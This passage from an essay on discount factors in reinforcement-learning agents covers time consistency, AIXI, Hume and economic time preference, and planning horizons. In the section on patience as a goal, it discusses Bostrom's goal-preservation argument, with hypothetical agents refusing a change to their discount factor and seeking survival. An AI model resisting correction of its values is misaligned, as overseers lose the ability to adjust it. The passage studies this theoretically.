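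Economists have since split the result into separate properties. Millner and Heal (2018) define time consistency, time invariance and stationarity, and note that any two imply the third, which Yoram Halevy had observed in a simpler setting in 2015. Preferences are time invariant if they depend only on delays, not on the date of the choice, as in a sliding matrix. They are stationary if adding the same delay to two rewards never changes which one the person prefers today. Preferences can have one of these properties without the other two. Quadratic weights attached to dates are only time consistent, and sliding hyperbolic weights are only time invariant. The agent whose γ falls from 0.95 to 0.75 has preferences that are stationary at each step but neither invariant nor consistent.

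*Time consistency and stationarity* finds some intuitive appeal in consistency but none in stationarity. This matters for the choice of discount because consistency alone does not imply geometric weights. Strotz's conclusion also assumes that weights depend only on delay, which is not true of an agent whose foresight grows with age.

### Right or up

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly inconsistency can turn out with a version of Hutter's example of a single reward that grows while the agent waits. At each step the agent can go up or go right. Going up at step $t$ gives a reward of $t/(t+1)$, after which nothing more happens, and going right gives no reward. The reward for going up is therefore 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on.

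An agent with a moving window of two steps counts the present reward and the next one equally. At step 1 it can have 1/2 now, or go right and collect 2/3 at step 2, so it goes right. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it goes right again. Waiting one more step always looks better, so the agent goes right forever and gets 0.

A longer window does not help. An agent that counts the next million rewards always plans to go up at the last step of its window, but the window moves forward with every step, so the agent never goes up. The only moving-window agent that earns any reward is the one that counts just the present reward, because it goes up immediately and receives 1/2.

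A geometric agent stops. With γ = 0.9, the value at the outset of going up at step $t$ is $0.9^t\,t/(t+1)$.

| Go up at step | Reward | Value at the outset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 0.525 |

The agent plans to go up at step 3. When it gets there, it compares 0.75 for going up now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for waiting one more step, and goes up as planned. Lattimore and Hutter number the steps from 0 in their formula for this agent and from 1 in their later discussion of the same environment, but the agent collects 0.75 either way.

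Inconsistency can also be nearly harmless. Suppose the agent has sliding hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + 0.03 × delay). At step 1 it plans to go up at step 6 for a reward of 6/7, but at step 4 it decides to go up at step 5 instead, for 5/6. By the weights it had at step 1, the new plan is worth about 0.001 less. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs with a moving window rarely seem to be seriously inconsistent, presumably because few games reward postponement in this way.

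### What a small inconsistency can cost

Rounding errors in a computer make even geometric weights slightly inconsistent, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that a small inconsistency can't lead to a large loss. They measure the loss by regret, which is the value of the best plan at step 1 minus the value of what the agent gets if it recalculates its best action at every step. Both values use the weights of step 1.

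The bound depends on how far each discount vector is from the next one. Let $\Delta_{k,k+1}$ be the sum of the differences between $d^k$ and $d^{k+1}$, each taken as a positive number, over all steps from $k+1$ onwards. Then

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\varepsilon+\Delta_{1,2}+\Delta_{2,3}+\cdots+\Delta_{t-1,t},$$

where $t$ is the first step from which no policy can be expected to earn more than ε by the weights of step 1. (The 2011 paper had an additional term for the distance between the vectors of steps 1 and $t$, which the later version removes.)

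The proof goes step by step. When the agent recalculates at step 2, its new plan is at least as good as the old one under the new weights. Under the old weights, the new plan can be worse, but only to the extent that the two sets of weights differ. Since no reward is larger than 1, this loss is at most $\Delta_{1,2}$. Adding up the losses from every step gives the bound.

The bound may be too weak to be useful for very inconsistent agents. In right-or-up, the agent with a two-step window has a regret of 2/3, since its best plan at step 1 was worth 2/3 and it gets 0. The bound is 2, but no stream of rewards could be worth more than 2 to this agent.

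In other environments, an agent can lose almost as much as the bound allows. Lattimore and Hutter describe one where, at each step, the agent gives no weight to the present reward and full weight to every later reward before a deadline. It can start collecting a steady stream of rewards at any step, and the rewards are slightly larger the longer it waits. Since the agent gives no weight to the reward it loses by waiting one more step, it always waits. With a deadline at step 12 and one setting of their parameters, the agent's plan at step 1 is worth 9.9, but it ends up with 0. The bound on this loss is 10.02.

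The result also applies to an agent with consistent weights that can compute only $N$ steps ahead. It acts as if all rewards beyond its search depth had a weight of 0, and because this cutoff moves forward with the agent, its discounting becomes inconsistent. But each vector differs from the next only at the one step newly within the search depth, so the regret is at most roughly the sum of the weights from step $N$ to step $2N$. That sum shrinks to 0 as the search gets deeper if the weights have a finite sum.

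With γ = 0.95 and a search depth of 100 steps, the bound is about 0.6% of the total weight. This excludes rewards the agent could not see at step 1, which account for about another 0.6%. The agent falls short of the best plan by at most about 1.2% of the total weight, and the same figures apply at every age. With a depth of 14 steps, close to this agent's effective horizon, the corresponding figure is about 74%, which guarantees very little.

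With quadratic weights, a search of fixed depth covers a shrinking share of the remaining weight as the agent ages. A 100-step search covers about 99% of it at step 1 but about 1% at step 10,000. A designer who wants an agent's foresight to grow with age must therefore make its search deepen at the same rate.

In right-or-up, a very shallow search is enough if the weights are geometric. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 computes only the present step and the next one. At step 1 it compares 0.5 for going up now with 0.6 for going up at the next step, and waits. At step 2 it compares 0.667 with 0.675 and waits. At step 3 it compares 0.75 with 0.72 and goes up, as the agent with unlimited search does. The agent that postpones forever searches just as far, but it gets 0 because it gives both rewards the same weight.

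### A game among future selves

The agent that postpones forever in right-or-up does not foresee that it will change its mind. An agent that knows how its weights will change has other options, and Strotz described two. It can precommit by restricting its own later choices. Lattimore and Hutter's example is a recovering alcoholic who becomes short-sighted in the evenings and so pours the alcohol away in the morning. If the agent cannot precommit, it can use what Strotz called consistent planning and look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

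According to *Variance strikes back* (2025), Robert Pollak, and then Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, developed Strotz's idea of consistent planning into a game between an agent's successive selves. Lattimore and Hutter extend this game to their general setting. Each time step has its own player, who chooses only that step's action and judges the whole stream of rewards by that step's discount vector.

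Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which, at step 1, the agent gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3. At step 2, it gives weights of 3 and 1 to the rewards at steps 2 and 3. The agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and nothing afterwards. Or it can take 1 at step 1 and then choose, at step 2, between 3 followed by 0 and 1 followed by 3.

| Stream of rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
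|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that ignores its future change of mind aims for the stream worth 9. At step 2 it switches to the other stream and ends up with 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 immediately, which is worth 8. If it could commit itself at step 1, it would get 9.

The agent uses backward induction, working back from the last step as AIμ does when it plans, except that each self chooses by its own weights. The resulting policy is a sub-game perfect equilibrium, which means that after any history, no other action would be better by the current self's weights, given that all later selves follow the policy.

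Backward induction requires a last step, which an agent that runs forever doesn't have. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists for every discount matrix and every environment in their setting. They assume that the agent has finitely many actions and observations, and that distant rewards matter less and less, either because the weights have a finite sum or because the rewards themselves fade. Their proof first sets all rewards after some step to 0, which makes backward induction possible, and then moves that step further and further away. The resulting equilibria always include a sequence of policies that agree with one another for longer and longer, and the policy this sequence approaches is an equilibrium of the endless game.

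The proof does not give a way to compute the equilibrium. Gan and colleagues give a constructive proof for an agent whose γ changes with age, provided that the environment has finitely many states and the value that γ approaches meets a mild condition. They also show that no algorithm can always decide in polynomial time whether some equilibrium begins with a given action. When γ is constant, an algorithm can find a best policy in polynomial time.

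Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, consider simpler policies that depend only on the current state of the environment. If the sliding weights are not geometric, there may be no equilibrium in such policies unless the selves can randomise. Lattimore and Hutter avoid this problem because their policies can depend on the whole history, and therefore on the date.

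Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, extend the existence result for randomised policies to environments with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards. They also study computing an equilibrium by guessing how future selves will act, finding the best response, using that as the new guess, and repeating. With a small bonus for randomising, this procedure converges quickly if discounting is strong enough. It can fail when discounting is weak, and in one two-state example it ends up alternating between two policies even though there is only one equilibrium.

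An agent can also have too many equilibria. In right-or-up, the agent with a two-step window has exactly two. Its selves can all expect one another to go up at even steps, or at odd steps. If they expect even steps, the self at step 1 waits, because the self at step 2 will collect 2/3. The self at step 2 goes up, because otherwise nobody would until step 4, which is outside its window. The agent therefore gets 2/3 at step 2 in this equilibrium, and 1/2 at step 1 in the other.

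Either outcome is much better than the 0 that the agent gets when it does not foresee its own behaviour, and the self at step 1 would choose the policy that yields 2/3. But the agent's weights alone do not determine which policy its later selves will follow. A longer window makes this worse, and with a window of 100 steps the agent has 100 equilibria, which yield anything from 1/2 to 100/101. Lattimore and Hutter see this lack of uniqueness as a further reason to use time-consistent weights.

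They also prove that equilibrium play can differ from maximising reward under any single discount vector. In their example, a random first move sends the agent to one of two branches. In both, the agent can take 4 immediately and get nothing afterwards, or aim for the stream 1, 1, 3. In one branch, a reward of 3 would tempt a later self to abandon that stream, so the agent takes the 4. In the other, the tempting reward is only 1, so the later self keeps to the stream and the agent chooses it. Any single discount vector gives each stream the same value in both branches, so an agent maximising under it would make the same choice in both, unless the two streams tied exactly.

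### What the theorem leaves free

The characterisation theorem also implies that an agent will be consistent if it starts with any discount vector at step 1 and uses the same weights at every later step. Lattimore and Hutter point out that every consistent matrix arises this way, apart from rescaling. The weights do not have to decline smoothly, or at all. They could be 0 at every seventh step, or all of the weight could be on the reward at step 1,000.

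In right-or-up, consistent agents all do what they planned at the start, but they collect different rewards depending on their discount weights. With γ = 0.5, the agent goes up immediately and gets 1/2. With γ = 0.999, it waits until step 31 and gets 31/32. An agent that cares only about step 1,000 waits until then and gets 1000/1001.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) use this freedom in reinforcement learning. Their method, in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, lets a designer choose almost any declining discount function, attach its weights to dates, and train a policy that can change with the date. With the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a one-step delay halves a reward's weight at the start but reduces it by only about 9% nine steps later. On Atari games, agents trained this way did better than agents trained with an earlier method that combined hyperbolic weights with a policy that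 ignored the date.

Moghimi and colleagues also show how much the choice of weights can matter when every candidate is consistent. In their grid world, an agent can head for a nearby target with an average reward of 20 or a slightly more distant one with an average reward of 35. With γ = 0.8, the agent values the distant target at 17.9 and the near one at 16, so it goes for the distant one. With hyperbolic weights it goes for the near target, because the values become 8.75 for the distant target and 10 for the near one.

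Once a designer has chosen the first vector, consistency fixes all the others. To make an agent patient from step 1,000 onwards, the designer has to build that patience into its weights at step 1, so that the agent already gives rewards after step 1,000 the same relative weights as it will later. Consistency therefore restricts how an agent's weights can change with age, but it gives no reason to prefer γ = 0.999 to γ = 0.5, or either of them to quadratic weights.

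## The view that time preference is part of the goal

Since consistency gives no reason to prefer one discount function to another, the choice may simply reflect what the agent wants. On this view, a patient agent and an impatient one have different goals, just as an agent that wants to win at chess has a different goal from one that wants to count grains of sand.

### Two agents with nothing left to learn

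Two copies of AIμ, which knows its environment and has unlimited computing power, can each have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in ten steps. (Rewards of 0.5 and 1 would fit AIXI's usual scale and give the same choices, since only the ratio matters.) The copy with γ = 0.9 values the later reward at 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, and takes the 1. The copy with γ = 0.95 values it at about 1.20 and waits. An agent with γ of about 0.933 would value the two options equally.

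Neither copy has made a mistake. Both know that the later reward will arrive, and each can work out what the other will do and why. The impatient copy can calculate that it would wait if its γ were 0.95, but this gives it no reason to wait. If two agents can differ only in what they know, how well they reason and what they want, these two must differ in what they want.

Bostrom argues that most intelligent agents have reason to improve their reasoning but keep their final goals, because a future self with different goals would not serve the present ones. Suppose the choice is one step away and someone offers to raise the impatient copy's γ to 0.95 first. If it refuses, it will get 1 at the next step, which is worth 0.90 to it today. If it accepts, it will wait and get 2 ten steps later, which is worth only 0.63 to it today, so it refuses. The patient copy would refuse the opposite change,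 which would reduce the value of its future from 1.14 to 0.95. Both copies try to preserve γ, whereas an agent with a limited search depth would normally welcome a free increase in that depth.

The argument is weaker for time-inconsistent discounts. The agent that postpones forever in right-or-up can also have full knowledge and unlimited computing power, but it does badly by its own discount weights, so its goals cannot fully explain its behavior.

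The argument also depends on judging each agent's skill by that agent's own weights. Someone who judged both copies by total reward would give the patient copy a score of 2 and the impatient copy a score of 1, and could call the impatient copy less competent.

### Hume on preferring a lesser good

David Hume argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, "Of the influencing motives of the will") that reason alone never moves anyone to act. People can discover by reasoning that one thing causes another, but the discovery makes no difference to them if they don't care about either. A passion is therefore unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or leads a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise reason can neither justify nor condemn it. One of Hume's examples of a preference that is not contrary to reason is that of a person who prefers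 "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater".

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 wrongly believes that the later reward has only a 50% chance of arriving. It values that reward at 0.60, so it takes the reward of 1 instead. This choice is unreasonable in Hume's sense because it rests on a false belief, and the agent will wait once it learns the truth. Hume expected passions to give way like this as soon as people see their mistake. The impatient copy of AIμ has no false belief to correct, and taking the smaller reward is an effective way to get what it values most.

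Hume's claim is stronger than the goal view needs. The impatient copy is choosing the greater good as measured by its own weights. But Hume would find nothing contrary to reason in the copy taking the reward of 1 even if it agreed that a reward of 2 is the greater good no matter when it arrives.

Hume also explained why patience can seem to come from reason. Some desires, such as the general appetite for good, are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason. In a later section of the *Treatise*, he added that the same good causes a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is distant. On this account, a person who waits for the larger reward is following a calm desire, and one who takes the smaller reward is following a violent one.

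Sugden (2020), in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, points out that Hume departs from this account in his theory of justice, where he treats some impatient choices as errors. When people switch from a larger, later option to a smaller, sooner one, Hume explains the switch as short-sightedness that departs from their "true" preferences. The goal view can accept this explanation for people who switch, since they have two conflicting preferences and may disown one of them. The explanation does not apply to the two copies of AIμ, which never switch because they have geometric weights.

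### The discount rate as a taste

Economists had different reasons for coming to treat impatience as a taste. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes how nineteenth-century writers explained impatience by psychological causes, such as the discomfort of self-denial. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk thought people had too little imagination to appreciate their future wants, which made impatience a kind of defect. But he also began to analyse saving as a division of resources, much like dividing income between housing and food. In 1930 Irving Fisher drew this as a graph, with this year's consumption on one axis and next year's on the other. On such a graph, a preference for this year over next has the same form as a preference for housing over food.

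Paul Samuelson's model of 1937 reduced all the psychological causes to one number, the discount rate ρ. A person at time $t$ values a stream of consumption $c_t,c_{t+1},\dots$ at

$$U_t=\sum_{k}\left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^{k}u(c_{t+k}),$$

where $u$ measures how much the person enjoys consumption in a single period. The fraction $1/(1+\rho)$ is the same thing as γ, so the impatient copy of AIμ has a discount rate of about 11% per step and the patient one about 5%. Both $u$ and ρ describe the person, and the model places no more restriction on how impatient someone is than on how much they like food.

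Samuelson's main aim, however, was to measure utility. Fievet (2021) explains in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson imagined giving someone money to spend over a period, with interest on whatever they had not yet spent. Their spending pattern would show how quickly extra income loses its value to them, if the experimenter knew their discount rate. Samuelson suggested finding that rate by looking for the interest rate at which the person spends the same amount at every moment, because the reward for waiting then exactly offsets their impatience. This treats the discount rate as a fact about an individual that an experiment can discover. But Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of discounted utilities, and he disavowed any connection between the model and welfare.

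A later result seems to make impatience a matter of logic. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) studied preferences over endless consumption programmes. He assumed, among other things, that small changes to a programme change its value only slightly, that postponing two programmes equally does not change which one a person prefers, and that there is a best programme and a worst one. He proved that these assumptions imply impatience for broad classes of programmes. Roughly, if late improvements counted as much as early ones, an improvement in every period would add up to an infinite gain, so the best programme could not have a finite value.

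But the assumptions do not determine how impatient a person should be. Geometric discounting meets them with any γ between 0 and 1, so both copies of AIμ do too. According to Frederick and colleagues, Koopmans did not argue that the model was psychologically realistic or a good guide to how people should choose.

*Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* describes the argument from consumer sovereignty, which applies the view that impatience is a taste to public policy. People save until the interest on further saving no longer makes up for consuming less today. The market rate therefore reflects how they trade the present against the future, and a government that defers to its citizens' tastes can use that rate to judge public investments.

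Frederick and colleagues give some evidence that people regard their own impatience as a taste. People's choices violate almost every assumption of Samuelson's model in at least some situations, but those who make these choices do not generally regard them as errors. This evidence is indirect, because choices in experiments can reflect any reason for caring less about a later outcome, including doubt about whether it will happen. They use "time discounting" to cover all these reasons and distinguish it from time preference. AIμ's choice isolates time preference, because the later reward is certain and the numbers already measure its worth at the time it arrives.

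If impatience is a taste, it needs no justification, but the philosopher Derek Parfit offered one. He argued that a person's hopes, loves and ideals gradually change, so a distant future self is less fully the same person, and caring less about that self cannot be irrational. Impatience would then follow from a deeper value. Shane Frederick tested whether people who see themselves as changing more are also more impatient. He asked people how similar they were to themselves five years earlier and how similar they expected to be in five years' time, and found no relation between their answers and how heavily they discounted money. This was the only such study the review could cite.

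### Patience and the orthogonality thesis

If time preference is part of the goal, the orthogonality thesis fits AIXI more neatly. The goal consists of the reward signal and the discount weights, and the intelligence consists of the learner and the planner. Choosing a goal and an intelligence then determines the agent, which it would not if the goal were only a reward signal. Any level of intelligence could be combined with any degree of patience.

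Bostrom seems to accept this view. In a note to *The Superintelligent Will*, he lists reasons why a superintelligence without serious rivals might leave some technology undeveloped, including "a very high discount rate that strongly discourages investment". He does not suggest that such an agent would be less intelligent.

Another of his notes considers whether an agent that discounts geometrically would eventually stop acquiring resources. The speed of light limits how fast its territory can grow, while its discount weights shrink exponentially, so resources in the distant future are worth almost nothing to it today. Bostrom replies that the cost of acquiring them also lies in the distant future and is discounted at the same rate. The agent's choice therefore depends on the delay between paying for a probe and benefiting from it. Suppose a space probe always costs 1 and brings back 2 ten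 steps later. The patient copy of AIμ will launch one at every opportunity, however late, while the impatient copy never will. Two agents with the same intelligence and the same reward signal could therefore differ in whether they ever leave their home planet.

This makes Bostrom's companion thesis, instrumental convergence, harder to apply. According to that thesis, agents with a wide range of final goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as survival and resources. His argument that agents will seek survival begins with an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future". An agent with γ = 0.1 gives 90% of its weight to the present step, so it has little reason to sacrifice anything now to survive. If intelligence puts no limit on impatience, we can use the thesis to predict what an agent will do only if the agent is patient enough.

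Bostrom's example of a strange preference in an intelligent agent also concerns time. He borrows it from Parfit, who imagined a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday but minds it as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Bostrom takes no position on whether this is irrational, but says the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

The man's preferences are inconsistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. On Monday he gives Tuesday no weight compared with Wednesday, but on Tuesday he gives both days equal weight. On Monday he would book a painful operation for the next day to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday, and on Tuesday morning he would try to cancel it. Critics could say that a skilled planner would not keep undoing his own plans. This objection does not apply to an agent with a constant γ of 0.9, so ordinary impatience suits Bostrom's purpose better than Parfit's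 example does.

### Whether AIXI becomes a family of agents

If each discount function gives AIXI a different goal, then "AIXI" refers to a family of agents, which is awkward for a theory that Hutter presented as parameter-free. A defender of this view can reply that AIXI was already a family, since anyone can give it a different reward signal.

This reply does not quite work for AIXI as Hutter defined it, because the rewards are part of the history. Two copies with the same history take the same action, even if one copy's rewards came from a chess program and the other's from a machine that counts sand. A single rule therefore covers every reward signal. Changing γ changes the rule, so two copies with different values of γ can act differently even when their histories are the same.

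The reply does work for Wyeth and Hutter's more general agent. Its designer has to build the utility function into the agent, so two agents with the same history can already act differently because they have different goals. A discount function is then part of the utility function.

Even if AIXI is a family of agents, that does not show whether the discount is part of an agent's goals or its intelligence. AIXI's behaviour also depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs, and that choice affects its beliefs. The objection therefore casts doubt on whether AIXI is a single agent, but not on whether patience is a goal.

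### A preference that names no outcome

Goals are usually specific, such as winning a game or making diamonds. A discount applies in the same way to every kind of reward, so it looks more like a general trait of the agent. Samuelson's model depends on this uniformity. Frederick and colleagues remark that if people discounted each kind of good at its own rate, economists would have to speak of "banana time preference" and "vacation time preference".

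Other values are as general as time preference. A person who cares half as much about strangers as about friends may apply that weight to strangers' food, health and pleasure alike. The weight doesn't specify any outcome, but it is clearly part of what the person values. AIXI's rewards don't specify any outcome either, because they are only numbers.

People's discounting is also less uniform than the model requires. Richard Thaler found that people were on average indifferent between \$15 now and \$60 in a year, between \$250 and \$350, and between \$3,000 and \$4,000. With continuous compounding, these answers imply annual discount rates of 139%, 34% and 29%. People also discount gains more heavily than losses, and in many studies a substantial share would rather take a loss immediately than delay it. Human impatience thus depends partly on what is delayed, as an ordinary preference would.

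A more direct reply makes the date part of the outcome. The impatient copy of AIμ then has a utility of 0.70 for "a reward of 2 in ten steps" and a utility of 1 for "a reward of 1 now". It prefers the second outcome to the first, and the description of its goal needs no separate discount.

For choices between single rewards with known dates, the division between the discount and the rest of the utility function is partly arbitrary. Fievet cites a 1982 theorem by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein, which shows that many pairs of discount rate and utility function can represent the same preferences. For example, the impatient copy has γ = 0.9 and values a reward of $x$ at $x$. An agent with γ = 0.95 that values it at $x^{0.487}$ would make the same choices between single dated rewards. It values the reward of 2 in ten steps at 1.40 × 0.60, or about 0.84, so it also takes the reward of 1.

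The two agents have different preferences when there is risk. The impatient copy of AIμ is indifferent between a certain 1 now and a 50% chance of 2 now, while the other agent prefers the certain 1. AIμ has preferences over gambles as well as dates, so changing its γ changes what it prefers.

Treating dates as part of the outcome works only if the weights are time-consistent. Under sliding hyperbolic weights, the relative importance of two dates changes as they approach, so no single list of utilities for dated outcomes can represent the agent's preferences at every step. A defender of the goal view has to say either that the agent's goal changes at every step, or that the agent has one constant goal, to get rewards soon, where "soon" refers to different dates as time passes.

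## The view that a short horizon is a lack of competence

A chess player who never looks more than two moves ahead shows a lack of skill rather than a preference. Hutter treats a short horizon the same way in his objection to geometric discounting, which is that a horizon of 5 steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. *Universal Intelligence* repeats the objection and concludes that "a limited farsightedness is not acceptable" in a measure of universal intelligence. On this view, shortening an agent's horizon makes it less able, much as shrinking its memory would.

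### "Can" and "will not"

Hutter wrote in 2006 that an agent with γ = 0.95 "can/will not plan farther than about 10-20 cycles ahead". A year later, Legg and Hutter wrote only that such an agent "will not". An agent that cannot plan further lacks computing power or knowledge, whereas one that will not could work out what happens at step 100 but gives it very little weight.

Suppose the only reward is a 1 for winning a single game of chess. A program that searches 5 moves ahead, and has no way of judging unfinished positions, cannot distinguish good moves from bad ones until the game is nearly over. AIμ with a γ of about 0.87 also has an effective horizon of 5, so the weight it gives a reward halves every five moves. But it has unlimited computing power and follows every line of play to the end. A certain win in 40 moves is worth 1/256, and a move that gives up the win is worth 0, so AIμ makes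 the winning move.

The discount affects this agent's play only when it faces a trade-off. It prefers a 60% chance of winning in 20 moves, worth about 0.04 to it, to a certain win in 40, worth about 0.004. It would also give up that certain win for an immediate reward of 0.01. The agent plays badly if judged by games won, but perfectly by its own weights. A horizon of 5 is too short for chess if it is a search depth, but if it comes from a discount, it is too short only by the standards of someone who cares about winning more than the agent does.

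Legg and Hutter give their own example of an agent on a playground slide. In each cycle the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next cycle. The reward for sliding is 16 times the reward for resting in the same cycle, and all rewards halve from one cycle to the next. An agent that maximises only its next reward rests. An agent that maximises the sum of its next two rewards climbs, because this yields about five times as much reward over two cycles. Legg and Hutter rank the second agent as more intelligent.

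The first agent rests because it lacks the means to estimate a reward two cycles away. But an ideal planner with γ = 0.1 would rest too, since it values the slide at only 0.8 times the reward for resting now. Legg and Hutter score agents by total reward, so both get the same low score on the slide. Their paper also describes a discount as defining "a temporal preference", wording that fits the view that the discount is part of the agent's goal.

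### One discount factor for scoring, another for planning

Reinforcement learning can separate the two claims by using two discount factors. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish an evaluation discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, from a guidance discount factor, γ. The first is part of the problem definition and determines how good a policy is. The second is a setting of the planner. If the planner has a perfect model of the environment and enough computing power, no value of γ does better than $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. Jiang and colleagues studied the case where the model comes from limited data.

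They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action in each state could lead to five states, with random probabilities, and earned an average reward between 0 and 1. Each data set contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, and they generated 1,000 data sets of each size for every environment. They estimated the probabilities and rewards from each data set and computed the best policy for the estimated model under guidance factors from 0 to 0.99. They then scored each policy in the true environment with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ = 0.99.

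Plans were scored with a discount factor of 0.99, but planning with a lower factor produced higher scores. The best guidance factor, the one used for planning, averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. By the 1/(1−γ) measure, a planner with γ = 0.65 looks about 3 steps ahead, whereas the scoring horizon is 100 steps.

The reason is overfitting, or treating chance patterns in the data as facts about the world. If an action has led to a good state both times the agent tried it, the estimated model predicts that it always will. A far-sighted planner bases long plans on such errors, while a short-sighted one relies mostly on immediate rewards, which are easier to estimate.

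Jiang and colleagues made this precise by fixing the rewards and counting the policies that would be optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities. With γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. Raising γ can add policies to this set but never removes any. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, the set contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is close to 1, if the highest reward is not available in every state. A planner with more data can safely choose from a larger set.

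The proof that every policy optimal in some environment at a lower γ is also optimal in some environment at a higher γ works by slowing the environment down. For example, if a policy is best for γ = 0.5, the same policy is best for γ = 0.9 in a modified environment where the agent stays where it is with probability 8/9 at each step.

They also proved a bound on the loss from planning with an estimated model. Let $n$ be the number of times the data contain each action in each state, $N_\gamma$ the number of policies in the set, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the planner knows them, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is no more than

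$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\;+\;\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A|N_\gamma}{\delta}}.$$

The first term is the loss from neglecting late rewards, and it shrinks to 0 as γ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ but shrinks with more data. The bound explains why an intermediate γ can be best, but it is too loose to identify the best value. With γ = 0.9 and $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ = 0.99, the first term alone is 90, while the most any policy can be worth is 100.

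The numbers also depend on the random environments. Since each action can lead to half of all the states, an agent's position after a few steps depends little on where it started, and planning far ahead helps little. In chess, an early mistake can decide the game, so the best guidance factor would presumably be much higher.

In a related experiment, Jiang and colleagues limited a planner's computing power but kept its model accurate. The planner, UCT, samples futures before each move, and they tested it on a standard problem whose episodes last hundreds of steps. They let it sample 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures per move and varied how many steps each sample covered. UCT always earned the most at an intermediate depth of less than 20 steps, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. When it had few samples, it made worse decisions by spreading them over long futures than by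 concentrating them on the near future.

These results complicate the idea that a longer horizon indicates greater competence. When data is scarce, a planner with a guidance factor of 0.99 does worse than one with a factor of 0.6, even by a standard that gives the distant future heavy weight. The agent lacks data or computing power, and a short horizon is a sensible way to cope with that.

Later work supports this reading. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) addressed a question that Jiang and colleagues had left open. The set of possibly optimal policies appears to grow gradually with γ rather than in a sudden jump, which makes γ a useful control. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best planning horizon gets longer with better prior knowledge as well as with more data. The best horizon may also vary within an environment. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error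 in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Xiao, Wu and colleagues let the planner look further ahead in states where its model's errors build up slowly, which helped their agents learn more efficiently.

### A lower discount factor as a penalty

Machine-learning engineers usually prevent overfitting by regularisation, which means adding a penalty that discourages extreme estimates. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for some common learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding such a penalty.

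Their main result concerns temporal-difference learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the value of each state $s$. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ and receiving reward $r$, it shifts $V(s)$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$. Suppose the problem specifies a factor of $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ but the engineer uses a lower γ. The agent then learns exactly the same estimates, step by step, as one that uses $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ with an added penalty of

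$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{2\gamma}\,V(s)^2,$$

once the engineer has rescaled the rewards and the learning rate by constant factors. For $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.05 times the squared estimate, the rewards are 10% larger and the learning rate is about 9% lower.

An engineer can get the same behaviour from two descriptions of an agent, one with a low discount factor and the other with a high discount factor and a penalty for large estimates. This equivalence supports the competence view. Nobody would read the penalty as a sign that the agent cares less about the future, so a low discount factor need not be one either.

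Amit and colleagues tested the effect on 1,000 random environments built on a 4×4 grid. When data were scarce, a lower discount factor gave much more accurate value estimates, and an ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters did about as well. Both helped less when the data covered some states much more thoroughly than others. The researchers then trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 time steps and scored them by total undiscounted reward. A factor of around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, while lower values, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot, generally did better with less training. The results varied widely between tasks, and the researchers recommend searching for the best factor for each task and amount of data.

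Some engineers raise γ as training proceeds. According to Amit and colleagues, OpenAI did this for OpenAI Five, its video game system. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that an agent whose γ changes with age will be time-inconsistent if γ expresses what it values. But if γ is only a guidance factor, raising it brings the planner closer to a fixed standard.

### When looking further ahead does not help

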